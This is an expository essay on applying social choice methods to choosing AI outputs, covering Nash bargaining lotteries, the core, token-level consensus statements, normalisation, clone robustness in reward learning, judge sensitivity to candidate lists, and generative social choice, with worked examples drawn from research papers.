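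Conley and Wilkie (1989), in *The Bargaining Problem Without Convexity*, keep symmetry and a single winner but require only weak efficiency, which rules out an outcome only if another is better for everyone. They published the rule as *An Extension of the Nash Bargaining Solution to Nonconvex Problems* (1996). The rule finds the Nash solution with lotteries allowed, draws a line to it from the disagreement point, and picks the farthest point along that line that can be reached without a lottery. They replace contraction independence with "ethical monotonicity", which requires that nobody benefit when the feasible set shrinks but its lotteries still include the old set's Nash solution.

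They assume that parties can always discard utility. For (3, 1) and (1, 3), the lottery solution is (2, 2), but their rule gives (1, 1), which means choosing one of the two texts and discarding two units of one party's gain. For (1, 1) and (2.5, 0.3), it gives about (1, 0.47), although (1, 1) is available. Discarding gains might make sense when they are money, but neither result corresponds to an available text.

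Conley and Wilkie defend the rule partly by claiming that any way of picking one product maximiser from several violates symmetry, continuity and contraction independence. The claim about contraction independence seems to be wrong for two evaluators. Always breaking ties in favour of evaluator 1 satisfies it, because removing other options can't change which of the tied options evaluator 1 likes best. Continuity is a real problem, however, because when (3, 1) and (1, 3) are tied, a tiny increase in either evaluator's gain from (3, 1) makes it the only winner, and a tiny decrease makes (1, 3) the only winner.

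### The Nash lottery

Lotteries restore convexity, although *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) notes that randomising is sometimes invalid or prohibited. Let gᵢ(c) be evaluator i's gain from candidate c, measured above the disagreement point, and let p(c) be the probability of returning c. The evaluator's expected gain from the lottery is

gᵢ(p) = Σ p(c)gᵢ(c), summing over candidates.

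The Nash lottery chooses the probabilities to

maximise Σ log gᵢ(p), summing over evaluators.

The objective is concave, so a lottery that no small change can improve is also the best overall. Suppose we move a small amount of probability t from the lottery as a whole to candidate c. Evaluator i's gain changes by t(gᵢ(c) − gᵢ(p)), so the objective changes at the rate

Σ (gᵢ(c) − gᵢ(p)) / gᵢ(p) = Σ gᵢ(c)/gᵢ(p) − n.

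The lottery is optimal exactly when this is never positive, which gives a simple test:

Σ gᵢ(c)/gᵢ(p) ≤ n for every candidate c.

The two sides are equal for every candidate with positive probability. In the running example, with gains measured from each evaluator's worst candidate, B passes this test, so the Nash lottery returns B with certainty. A candidate with gains (1, 1) fails when the alternative has gains (2.5, 0.3), because 2.5 + 0.3 = 2.8, which is more than 2. The Nash lottery then gives the alternative a probability of about 0.38, and the expected gains are about 1.57 and 0.73.

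The same mathematics applies to dividing money between projects. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) studies people who pool their contributions and whose utility is linear in the amount each project receives. In one example, two people contribute one unit each. The first values only project *a*, while the second values each unit spent on *a* at 1 and each unit spent on *b* at 3. Maximising the sum of utilities would put both units into *b*, which is worth nothing to the first person. Maximising the Nash product puts 1.5 into *a* and 0.5 into *b*, so the first person's whole contribution and half of the second's go to *a*.

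Brandl and colleagues prove that the spending chosen by the Nash product can always be divided among contributors so that nobody pays for a project they consider worthless. For a lottery over texts chosen the same way, we can therefore split the probability equally among the n evaluators and assign each evaluator's share only to texts from which it gains.

Their paper also describes a simple way to compute the lottery. Start with a positive probability for every candidate and repeatedly multiply each p(c) by

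(1/n) Σ gᵢ(c)/gᵢ(p).

Thomas Cover proved in 1984 that the product of gains converges to its maximum under this procedure. In the running example, the first step from equal probabilities raises A's probability to 0.298 and B's to 0.292. As D's probability then falls, evaluator 3's expected gain shrinks, so its preference for B over A counts for more and A loses its lead. Near the end, A's probability falls by about 7% at each step.

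Sometimes several lotteries are optimal. If four people approve of {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}, an even split between a and b gives the same product of expected utilities as an even split between c and d. Brandl and colleagues show that each person's expected utility is the same in every optimal lottery.

### Why no group can do better with its share

The Nash lottery also protects groups. Suppose each of n evaluators controls 1/n of the probability, so a group of k evaluators controls k/n. The group blocks a lottery p if it can use only its own share to make all its members at least as well off as under p, and at least one better off. In symbols, a group S blocks p if some lottery q satisfies

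(k/n)gᵢ(q) ≥ gᵢ(p) for every i in S,

with a strict inequality for at least one member. The core is the set of lotteries that no group can block.

The proof that the Nash lottery is in the core follows from the optimality test. If we average the test over the candidates in any lottery q, we get

Σ gᵢ(q)/gᵢ(p) ≤ n, summing over all evaluators.

If S blocked p, each of its k members would have a ratio of at least n/k, and one would have a larger ratio. Those k ratios would add up to more than n. The other evaluators' ratios can't be negative, so the total for all evaluators would also exceed n, which is impossible.

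In the running example, evaluator 3 can block A by putting its third of the probability on D, which raises its normalised gain from 0 to 1/3. Evaluators 1 and 2 can block C, and also the coin toss between A and D that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects. Both alternatives give them gains of 0.5, but they can get 0.67 by putting their two thirds of the probability on A. Nobody can block B. The leximin lottery over B and D is also in the core, so the Nash product isn't the only rule that selects a core outcome here.

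Proportionality is a stronger argument for the product. Suppose six of ten evaluators value only text P and the other four value only text Q. Maximising the sum of gains returns P every time, and maximising the minimum gives each text a probability of one half. The Nash lottery returns P with probability 0.6. In the α family of rules, the ratio between the two probabilities is (6/4)^(1/α), so it matches the ratio of the group sizes only when α = 1. When α is 2, P's probability is about 0.55. Brandl and colleagues cite a more general 2002 result by Anna Bogomolnaia and colleagues. Among rules that maximise a sum of some function of people's utilities, only the Nash product gives people who approve the same projects their full share of the spending.

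How we interpret the core also depends on what zero utility means. A group that takes its share of the probability gives up the rest, which the definition counts as worth zero to its members. If zero stands for a refusal, the definition compares the lottery with a system that refuses whenever the draw falls outside the group's share. If zero is each evaluator's worst candidate, the group's threat to take its share corresponds to no real event, so the core is a standard of proportional influence and not a prediction of what a dissatisfied group would do.

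### Writing a consensus statement token by token

A language model writes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, by Carter Blair and Kate Larson (preprint 2025, AAMAS 2026), applies the Nash lottery to this process. It represents the possible statements as a tree in which each branch adds a token, each branching point is an unfinished statement, and each endpoint is a complete statement.

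A language model prompted with a participant's opinion assigns a probability to each next token, and the product of these probabilities over a statement's tokens is the participant's utility for that statement. In a toy example, one participant wants solar power and the other wants nuclear power.

| Statement | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.56 | 0.63 |
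| Invest in clean energy, prioritising solar | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first statement is best for both participants, so the Nash lottery returns it with certainty. On a larger tree, the optimal lottery may include several statements. Blair and Larson convert that lottery into probabilities for each next token. If statements beginning "We" have a total probability of 0.6, and those beginning "We should" have 0.2, the generator continues "We" with "should" a third of the time. Choosing every token this way reproduces the original lottery exactly, so the method keeps the core guarantee.

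They checked the guarantee on small artificial trees with 81 possible statements. For every group of participants, they used a linear program to calculate the largest factor by which the group could multiply all its members' utilities using only its share of the probability. A factor above 1 means the group can block the lottery. The largest factor for the Nash lottery stayed at 1 however strongly the participants disagreed. A uniform lottery became steadily easier to block as disagreement increased, and always choosing the statement with the largest total utility became very easy to block. The first result follows from the theorem, so it mainly confirms that the program works. The other two show how much a group can lose under other methods, at least in this artificial setting.

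Real statements are too long for this method because the number of branches grows exponentially with length. Blair and Larson suggest grouping tokens into larger blocks and considering fewer statements. The resulting lottery is in the core for the remaining statements, but they prove it can be arbitrarily worse than the best lottery over the original ones. If the reduced tree loses a statement worth 0.9 to both participants and keeps only one worth 0.01 to both, the product of their utilities falls from 0.81 to 0.0001. The guarantee also doesn't cover statements that the generator never proposes.

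Using likelihood as a utility is more questionable. A statement's likelihood is the product of its token probabilities, so longer statements tend to get lower utilities. If a participant's model gives each token a probability of 0.5, a ten-token statement has a utility of about 0.001, and a twenty-token statement about 0.000001. Multiplying all of one participant's utilities by a positive constant doesn't affect which statement maximises the Nash product, but the length penalty varies between statements, so it can change the choice. It is also unclear why a likelihood of zero should represent what a participant gets without an agreement.

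Blair and Larson tested whether likelihood tracks what people think, using data from 42 people who had written down their views on abortion and rated five statements from 1 to 5. The correlation between likelihoods and ratings rose as the model saw more of each person's opinion, but they call it "still somewhat low" even with the full text. They averaged the log-probability over tokens, which removes most of the length penalty, so the test doesn't directly support the utilities in their lottery.

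### Searching for a single statement

Many applications need a single statement, and for these Blair and Larson maximise the utility of the least satisfied participant instead of the Nash product. They measure this with egalitarian perplexity, which is the highest perplexity any participant's model gives the statement. A model's perplexity for a text is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the tokens, so a lower value means a better fit. Egalitarian perplexity compares likelihoods directly between participants, so it lacks the Nash product's scale invariance. If one participant's model gives every statement a low probability, that participant will usually determine the score.

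They tested two ways of searching the tree. Finite lookahead examines short continuations, chooses the one with the best score, adds its first token and repeats. Beam search extends several unfinished statements at once and keeps the best few after each token. The comparison used three questions from the Habermas Machine's data and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Lookahead examined two choices at each of four steps, and beam search kept four unfinished statements. Best-of-N chose the one with the best egalitarian perplexity from four complete samples. The table gives egalitarian perplexity, averaged over three random seeds.

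| Method | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 3.22 | 2.66 | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.29 | 3.83 | 4.43 | 4.18 |
| Best-of-4 | 8.57 | 6.70 | 3.77 | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine, prompted Llama | 10.58 | 10.39 | 8.03 | 9.67 |
| Habermas Machine, original statement | 17.18 | 15.71 | 14.18 | 15.69 |

Beam search did best on every question, and best-of-4 beat lookahead on the third. The comparison favours the search methods because they optimise the score shown in the table and because the same model wrote and evaluated their statements. The Habermas Machine instead chooses by predicted rankings, and a different model wrote its original statements.

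In a more demanding test from Blair and Larson's preprint, a Gemma model wrote statements on five questions, and Gemma and Llama each calculated the perplexities. GPT-4.1 also ranked the six methods' statements on behalf of each participant, and the last column gives the average of each method's worst rank. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Method | Gemma perplexity | Llama perplexity | Worst rank |
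|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best-of-10 | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best-of-5 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Habermas Machine, 5 candidates | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Best-of-50 came first on all three measures. Beam search was second when Gemma evaluated its own statements, but worse than best-of-5 when Llama evaluated them. Much of beam search's advantage under Gemma may come from fitting Gemma's probabilities closely. On this evidence, applying a simple rule to a larger number of complete samples seems at least as good as beam search, although the methods were not given equal amounts of computation.

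Neither search method has a fairness guarantee. Blair and Larson say they obtained none for single statements, and they recommend using the results as material for discussion rather than as binding decisions.

### Fairness before and after the draw

The core guarantee applies to expected gains, but a user receives only one text. Conley and Wilkie object to lotteries because people leave a negotiation with "outcomes of lotteries". In their example, two free people toss a fair coin to decide who will be the other's slave. Both may prefer the toss to remaining free, and it gives them equal chances, but the loser is unlikely to consider the result fair.

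In the running example, a coin toss between A and D is a Pareto improvement on C in expectation. But after the toss, either evaluator 3 or both of the others will have a gain of 0, while C gives every evaluator a normalised gain of at least 0.45. A developer who needs each answer to be acceptable may reasonably prefer C.

The Nash product can measure fairness before the draw, using expected gains, or after it, using the gains from the text drawn. The Nash lottery uses expected gains and maximises Σ log E[gᵢ]. The alternative is to maximise E[Σ log gᵢ], the average of the summed logarithms after the draw. No lottery can score higher on this second measure than the best single text it might return, so randomising is needed only to break a tie. For texts with gains of (1, 1) and (2.5, 0.3), a lottery between them scores highest on the first measure, while the text with gains of (1, 1) scores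 highest on the second.

A lottery is easier to defend when it is used repeatedly. If thousands of people ask the same controversial question and the system draws each response separately, each possible answer appears about as often as its assigned probability implies. A group that prefers one answer then sees it at about that rate, even though no individual user does. In a single irreversible decision, the losing side gets no such compensation. A developer can also remove any text that would be unacceptable on its own before calculating the lottery, since a dangerous answer is still dangerous when its probability is low.

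### Choosing answers to many prompts together

Evaluators can also compensate one another across prompts. Suppose a coding prompt has two possible answers, which give two evaluators gains of (1, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), and a history prompt has two with gains of (0.2, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Maximizing the product of the gains on each prompt selects (0.5, 0.5) both times, because 0.25 is greater than 0.2, for a total of (1, 1). Choosing the other answer both times gives (1.2, 1.2), which is better for both evaluators. A rule that is Pareto efficient on every prompt can therefore be inefficient overall.

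Allowing a lottery on each prompt reduces this loss but doesn't remove it. The Nash lottery for the coding prompt chooses (1, 0.2) with probability one third, for expected gains of 0.67 and 0.4. The expected gains are reversed for the history prompt, so they total about (1.07, 1.07) across the two prompts.

The problem is that the product does not trade one evaluator's gains against the other's at a fixed rate. A weighted sum with fixed weights avoids this because its total over all prompts is the sum of its totals for each prompt. If all the weights are positive, maximising it separately on each prompt also gives an efficient overall result.

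In 1981, Roger Myerson described this kind of conflict as a timing effect, where a group's choice can depend on whether it decides before or after learning which problem it faces. If the coding and history prompts are equally likely, both evaluators prefer a plan that gives each of them 0.6 on average to one that gives each 0.5. Once the coding prompt arrives, evaluator 2 would prefer to abandon the 0.6 plan. Myerson proved that an efficient rule whose choices don't depend on this timing must maximise a weighted sum of utilities.

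The Nash product can still be used once, on the evaluators' average gains across all prompts. A policy specifies an answer, or a lottery over answers, for each prompt. If prompt x occurs with frequency f(x), evaluator i's average gain under policy π is

Gᵢ(π) = Σ f(x)gᵢ(x, π), summing over prompts.

Maximising Σ log Gᵢ(π) gives the Nash policy. By the same reasoning as in the optimality test, this policy chooses answers that maximise

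Σ gᵢ(x, y)/Gᵢ(π)

on each prompt. The result is a weighted sum in which evaluator i's weight is 1/Gᵢ(π). The weights are the same for every prompt, and an evaluator that does badly overall has a larger weight.

When coding and history prompts are equally common in the example, the Nash policy gives both evaluators 0.6. If coding prompts make up 80% of the total, always choosing the more lopsided answers would give them 0.84 and 0.36. The Nash policy instead uses the (1, 0.2) answer for 70% of coding prompts, (0.5, 0.5) for the rest, and (0.2, 1) for every history prompt, which gives average gains of 0.72 and 0.432. Mixing answers across many similar prompts can replace a lottery, so the developer can approximate this policy without randomising.

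### Axioms for policies

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, derive the Nash product directly as a way to rank policies. Their setting is more general than a collection of prompts. A system moves through a series of states and takes an action in each one, and every action earns each of n agents a reward between 0 and 1. An agent's value for a policy is its expected total reward. They require a measure of a policy's fairness to satisfy four axioms:

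- If a policy is better for some agent and worse for none, it ranks higher.
- The ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each agent's values for them.
- Renaming the agents does not change the ranking.
- If one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two ranks equal to it.

They prove that if every state has at least four actions, the measure must rank policies by the product of the agents' values. The proof adapts Nakamura and Kaneko's result to policies. Ranking by the minimum value violates the first two axioms, and ranking by a weighted sum that gives worse-off agents larger weights violates the second.

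The argument depends mostly on the axiom about ratios, which implies that doubling an agent's value from 0.1 to 0.2 counts the same as doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8. This already suggests adding logarithms. Anyone who thinks that the worse-off agent's improvement matters more, or that the larger absolute improvement does, will reject the axiom. It also requires a meaningful zero, which here is a total reward of zero and for evaluators of text would be the disagreement point.

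Mandal and Gan prove that the Nash policy π gives every agent at least 1/n of what it would get under a policy that maximises the minimum. The optimality test implies a stronger result, that each agent gets at least 1/n of what it would get under any policy, including its own favourite. For any other policy π′, the ratios Gᵢ(π′)/Gᵢ(π) add up to at most n, so none can exceed n.

They also study how quickly a system can find a good policy when it doesn't know in advance where its actions lead. They measure regret, the total shortfall from the best policy's welfare over the learning period. Their lower bound on regret grows exponentially with the number of agents for the Nash product, but their upper bound for the minimum doesn't depend on that number. Part of this difference arises because, with H steps, each agent's value can be as large as H, so the product across n agents can be as large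 as Hⁿ and the shortfall can be larger too. The result therefore doesn't show that each agent loses exponentially more while the system learns.

### When to aggregate separately

A Nash policy requires each evaluator's units to mean the same thing on every prompt, a requirement that doesn't apply to the product on a single prompt. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier warned that raw reward scores may not meet it. If a reward model's gains are ten times larger on coding prompts merely because of how it was trained, the policy will give too much weight to that evaluator's preferences on coding relative to those on history.

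The policy also makes the answer to one prompt depend on how often users send other prompts. In the example, increasing the share of coding prompts raises evaluator 2's weight relative to evaluator 1's, even on history prompts. This is reasonable if evaluator 2 represents people who use the system for both subjects, since their gains on one can offset their losses on the other. It's harder to justify if different people ask the two kinds of question, because a better history answer doesn't help someone who received a worse coding answer.

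Some losses should not be offset by gains on other prompts. If one evaluator checks medical answers for dangerous doses, its gains on a thousand harmless prompts don't make up for one dangerous answer. A developer can require a minimum score from that evaluator on every medical prompt and use the Nash policy to choose among the answers that meet it.

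## When the candidates are a sample from a model

A model's outputs vary from one run to the next, and a larger sample contains more candidates. A rule may therefore select a different output even though no evaluator's preferences have changed.

### A losing candidate can change the winner

Suppose the generator in the running example also produces an output E, which evaluators 1, 2 and 3 score at 5, 3 and −6. All three evaluators prefer B to E, but E is evaluator 3's worst candidate, so adding it widens that evaluator's range from [−2, 2] to [−6, 2]. The table shows the effect on range-normalised scores.

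| Output | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 without E | Evaluator 3 with E | Product without E | Product with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.216 | 0.378 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.725 | 0.1125 | 0.181 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | — | 0 | — | 0 |

The product now selects A instead of B, and the minimum selects B instead of C. The sum selects A with or without E.

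Removing E moves evaluator 3's disagreement utility from −6 to −2. Nash's axiom, contraction independence, applies only when the disagreement point stays fixed, so this example doesn't violate it. But a program that takes the disagreement point from the menu still depends on irrelevant candidates, even though the product rule it uses satisfies the axiom.

Fixing the disagreement point in advance removes the reversal, because a new candidate can then change the winner only by becoming the winner. If the point stays at 0, 1 and −2, E gives evaluator 3 less than disagreement does, so the rule excludes E and B still wins with a product of 34.56. If the point is the refusal that the evaluators scored at −5, −2 and −8, A wins with a product of 630 whether or not E is present, since E's product is only 100.

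When the disagreement point is taken from the menu, an extra candidate switches the choice from B to A if evaluator 3 scores it below about −3.9 and the other evaluators' worst scores don't change. If one draw in a hundred is that bad for evaluator 3, four extra draws have about a 4% chance of including such an output, and a hundred extra draws have a 63% chance. The number of samples can therefore affect whether A or B is chosen. This effect is separate from the over-optimisation of learned scores, which also increases with more samples.

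### Normalising over efficient outputs

Another remedy is to ignore inefficient outputs when setting each evaluator's scale. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) measures each person's utility range only over the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-efficient lotteries. In the running example, the evaluators' lowest utilities on the frontier are 0, 1 and −2. Adding E doesn't change them, because E is not on the frontier.

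They use these ranges to measure how inefficient an option is. An option's value is the average of its normalised scores, and its inefficiency is the gap between that and the highest value. A has the highest value, so its inefficiency is 0. B's is 0.03, C's is 0.18 and D's is 0.33. E's is 0.67, because evaluator 3's score for it is −1 on the frontier scale.

Six axioms determine this measure except for its overall unit. The axiom about menus is a weaker version of Nash's that applies when there is no disagreement point. If removing some options changes neither each person's utility from their best option nor their utility from their worst efficient option, the differences in inefficiency between the remaining options must stay the same. Alvin Roth studied these two reference points in 1977. A dominated option can't affect either one, so it can't affect the comparison of the other options.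 Gonczarowski and Segev note that Arrow called the ordinary range-normalised sum "extremely unsatisfactory" for lacking this property.

Their measure uses a sum, so it selects A, but a developer could instead use the lowest utilities on the frontier as the disagreement point for the Nash product. B would then win with or without E. However, this only stops dominated candidates from changing the choice. Suppose the generator produces an output F with scores of 10.1, 5 and −6, which is slightly better than A for evaluator 1 and terrible for evaluator 3. F is on the frontier because no other output scores as high for evaluator 1. It therefore lowers evaluator 3's disagreement utility to −6. A then beats B with a Nash product of 160 to 121, even though F's own product is 0.

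### Copies and paraphrases

Samples from a language model are often near-duplicates, which social choice theorists call clones. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the model tends to concentrate its probability on a few kinds of answer, and each can appear in many wordings. The number of versions of each answer among the candidates then depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the outputs, and may have little to do with what evaluators want.

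Suppose evaluator 1 scores outputs P, Q and R at 1, 0 and 0, and evaluator 2 scores them at 0, 1 and 0.5. Under variance normalisation, the difference of 1 between P and Q becomes 1/σᵢ for each evaluator. Evaluator 1 favours P and evaluator 2 favours Q, so the evaluator with the smaller σᵢ gets its favourite. R can't win, because Q is as good for evaluator 1 and better for evaluator 2.

| Copies of Q on the menu | Evaluator 1's preference for P | Evaluator 2's preference for Q | Winner |
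|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.45 | Q |
| 2 | 2.31 | 2.41 | Q |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.50 | Tie |
| 4 | 2.68 | 2.62 | P |

Adding copies of Q makes Q lose, because P becomes a rarer exception among evaluator 1's scores and variance normalisation gives more weight to an evaluator who singles out one candidate. A larger sample doesn't solve this. If the generator writes Q two thirds of the time and P and R one sixth each, the proportions in a large sample approach those in the last row, so P almost always wins.

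Ranks are also sensitive to copies. In the running example, the sum of rank scores selects A. If the menu contains three copies of A, evaluator 3 ranks all of them below B, so B has three candidates below it instead of one. An output's rank score is the number of candidates below it, so B gets 2, 2 and 3 from the three evaluators, while each copy of A gets 3, 3 and 0. B now wins by 7 to 6 because the generator produced A three times.

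Exact copies of an output have no effect on range normalisation, which uses only the highest and lowest scores, or on the Nash product with a fixed disagreement point. They also do not change the expected gains from the Nash lottery, which can only divide an output's probability among its copies. Near-copies make little difference either, provided every evaluator gives them nearly the same score as the original.

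### Clones in reward learning

Near-duplicates can also distort a reward model before any evaluator scores the final menu. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines a training method as robust to approximate clones if adding a response very close to an existing one hardly changes the learned rewards. More exactly, for every tolerance δ there must be a distance ε such that, if the new response is within ε of an old one, the two receive rewards within δ of each other and no existing reward moves by more than δ. The definition assumes enough comparisons to know, for every pair of responses, how often annotators prefer one to the other.

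Standard training, which fits a single Bradley–Terry model with a penalty on large rewards, is provably not robust to copied answers. If every response can have its own reward, this method ranks responses by their average win rate against the others in the data, much like a Borda count, so a response that beats a frequently copied answer gains a win for every copy.

Their repair weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. In their illustration, the space is a unit square with responses at three of its corners. The next table shows the effect of adding a near-copy of the response at (1, 1).

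| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | — | 0.395 |

The two similar responses have a combined weight of 0.42, close to the original 0.375, and the other weights change only a little. The training method multiplies each comparison's contribution by the weights of both responses. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this makes the method robust to clones if each annotator's reward changes smoothly with distance. The resulting reward model ranks responses by a weighted average win rate, so a group of clones counts roughly as one opponent.

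The same idea works when choosing among finished candidates. If the three copies of A share the weight that one copy had, the rank sum selects A again. Variance normalisation already gives each candidate a weight p(y), and dividing Q's original weight among its four copies makes Q win again.

To illustrate the problem, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They trained reward models on two datasets, one with added clones and one without. Under standard training, adding the clones changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. Under weighted training, the averages hardly changed. They chose this case to show that clones can matter, and they do not claim to know how common such clones are in real training data.

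The repair also requires a way to measure distance between texts. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen text representation, distance measure and space used to calculate the weights. This is a serious limitation for medical answers. Two texts that recommend 5 and 50 milligrams of a drug could be very close on a general similarity measure, yet an evaluator should score them very differently. Treating them as clones would violate the assumption that rewards change smoothly with distance.

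Lotteries based on pairwise preferences don't fully avoid the problem. A maximal lottery is a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats, on average, in pairwise majority comparisons. Halpern and colleagues note that adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect it, but that adding near-copies can, however close they are.

### Judges that react to the list

A fixed disagreement point protects the choice only if each evaluator's score for an output stays the same when the other candidates change. A model judge that reads all the candidates at once may not score them this way.

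*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tests Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each. If each option had a fixed strength and its probability were its share of the total strength, adding a third option would not change the ratio of the first two probabilities. The researchers registered their hypotheses before testing and made 299,463 calls to the model. The options were labels for customer requests and news articles, and the main measure was the odds of the correct label against the strongest wrong one.

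On the two sets of customer requests, adding one option typically multiplied or divided these odds by about 1.2 to 1.7 (a change of 0.20 to 0.52 in their logarithm), after allowing for random variation between identical calls. Even an irrelevant news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability had an effect near the bottom of this range. The effect grew with the length of the list, and with 255 options the odds typically changed by a factor of nearly 3. These figures come from items on which both labels initially had a probability of at least 5%, so the model's clearest decisions may be more stable.

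The researchers also added paraphrases of the wrong label. If each label had a fixed strength, a paraphrase as strong as the original would have reduced the correct label's probability from 0.656 to about 0.49, but it fell only to 0.640. The model treated the paraphrase mostly as a substitute for the wrong label. This is sensible, but it means the model's probabilities describe the whole list and not each option separately.

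Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost eliminated these effects, but the option with the highest probability of "yes" was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the option Jev chose from a list. Comparing the options seems to help the model distinguish them. Unrelated questions in the same call had almost no effect, so a developer could combine the yes-or-no questions to make fewer calls.

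This is one study of a classifier, and a judge of long generated answers may behave differently. Even within the study, adding options barely affected a model built to score each option independently, but it affected an ordinary language model that read the options in its prompt more than it affected Jev. A developer can test a judge by having it score the same candidates with and without an extra one. If the scores change, showing each candidate beside the same fixed reference answers might keep some of the benefit of comparison without letting the other candidates affect its score.

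### Efficient compared with what?

Pareto efficiency is also a weaker guarantee when the menu is a sample. Suppose the generator could write an output G with scores of 9.5, 4 and 0, which all three evaluators prefer to B. If G doesn't appear among the samples, B is still efficient on the menu, and the Nash product may select it. If each draw has a 1% chance of producing G, a hundred draws miss it 37% of the time, and it takes about 300 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the chance is one in a million, it takes about three million draws.

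A weaker guarantee does hold for a sample. Suppose the disagreement point is fixed, the N draws are independent, and the rule selects the candidate with the largest product. If every evaluator gains from that candidate, any output that dominates it must have a larger product. If we draw one more output, all N + 1 draws are equally likely to have the largest product, so the last has at most a 1/(N + 1) chance of exceeding all the others. After 99 draws, the chance that the next one dominates the selected output is therefore at most 1%.

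This is enough to justify stopping when further sampling isn't worthwhile. But it concerns only what the same generator is likely to write next, so a much better answer could still exist that the generator almost never writes, such as one that needs an unusual idea to reconcile the evaluators.

The generator therefore has what political scientists call agenda power, meaning it can influence the decision by controlling the options. With the disagreement point fixed at 0, 1 and −2, C wins if the generator never writes B. If the generator writes only A and D, the product rule has no output from which every evaluator gains. Treating the evaluators symmetrically doesn't correct this bias, because symmetry applies only after the generator has supplied the candidates. Likewise, evaluator 3's claim to a third of the probability in a lottery is worth little if every candidate favors evaluators 1 and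 2.

### Generating candidates for the evaluators

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, address agenda power by making the search for new options part of the decision procedure. They give the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could choose only between remaining in the European Union and leaving it, so a compromise could not win however popular it might have been. Their method tries to represent n people with a list of k statements selected from all possible statements. It uses two operations, which they call queries:

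- A discriminative query takes a person and a statement and returns that person's utility for the statement.
- A generative query takes a group of people and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest utility within the group is as large as possible.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The first step is to request the statement that maximises the 20th-highest utility, assign it to the 20 people who like it most, and remove those people. The procedure then repeats this step with the remaining 80 people, and so on until everybody has a statement.

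If both queries work perfectly, the list satisfies balanced justified representation, which means that whenever at least n/k people would all give some statement a utility of θ or more, at least one of them has an assigned statement with a utility of θ or more. For example, suppose that 20 people all value some statement at θ or more. When the procedure first removed one of them, all 20 were still present at the start of that round, so the generative query could have returned the statement they like. Whatever it returned must therefore have had a 20th-highest utility of at least θ, so everyone removed in that round, including at least one of the 20, got at least θ.

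The alternative statement in this argument can be any possible text, so the guarantee is much stronger than efficiency within a sample. However, the guarantee requires utilities to be comparable between people, because the same threshold θ applies to everyone. For a single output, k is 1 and the procedure selects the text with the largest minimum utility. A developer who prefers the Nash product because the evaluators' scales differ would instead need a generative query that maximises the product.

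The guarantee also requires generative queries that cover enough people at once, which may be difficult if a prompt must describe each person's views. Fish and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee balanced justified representation if each generative query covers at most (n/k)(1 − 1/k) people, however many queries it makes. With 100 people and five statements, that limit is 16. Larger groups can still require an exponential number of queries. In the difficult cases, the queries miss a popular statement because every small group likes some other statement just as much, even though hardly anyone outside the group likes it.

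Real opinions are probably more structured than this. Fish and colleagues measure their complexity by the VC dimension, which here is the largest number of people for whom every possible subset could be separated from the rest by a statement that only its members rate above some threshold. If people and statements were points in a three-dimensional space of opinions, and people preferred statements closer to them, the VC dimension would be 4. When it is some finite number d, random groups of a size proportional to

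k⁴(d + log(k/δ))

are enough to obtain the guarantee with probability 1 − δ. This size doesn't grow with the population, but k⁴ is already 625 for five statements, so the result is mainly useful for very large populations.

### How well a language model answers the queries

Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o for both queries and tested it on the views of 100 US residents about abortion. To test the discriminative query, they asked the model to predict a person's 0-to-6 rating of a statement, using the person's written answers and ratings of four other statements. Its average error was 0.93. When two ratings differed, the model ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time.

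They found that GPT-4o was poor at identifying people who might agree, so they used a clustering algorithm for that step and asked the model only to write a statement for each cluster. In a separate test with random groups of four people, the model's statement had a higher minimum rating than any of the four members' own statements 61% of the time. The best of four generated statements did so 79% of the time. The same model predicted the ratings in this test. Beating four human statements also doesn't show that a text is the best one possible, which nobody can check directly because it would mean searching every possible text.

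In a test with real people, the full procedure produced five statements. The researchers showed these to 100 new participants and matched each statement to a group of 20. Of these participants, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o instead wrote five statements from a single prompt containing everyone's answers, 78 participants gave one of those two ratings. The evidence that the more complicated procedure represents people better is therefore fairly weak, at least on this topic.

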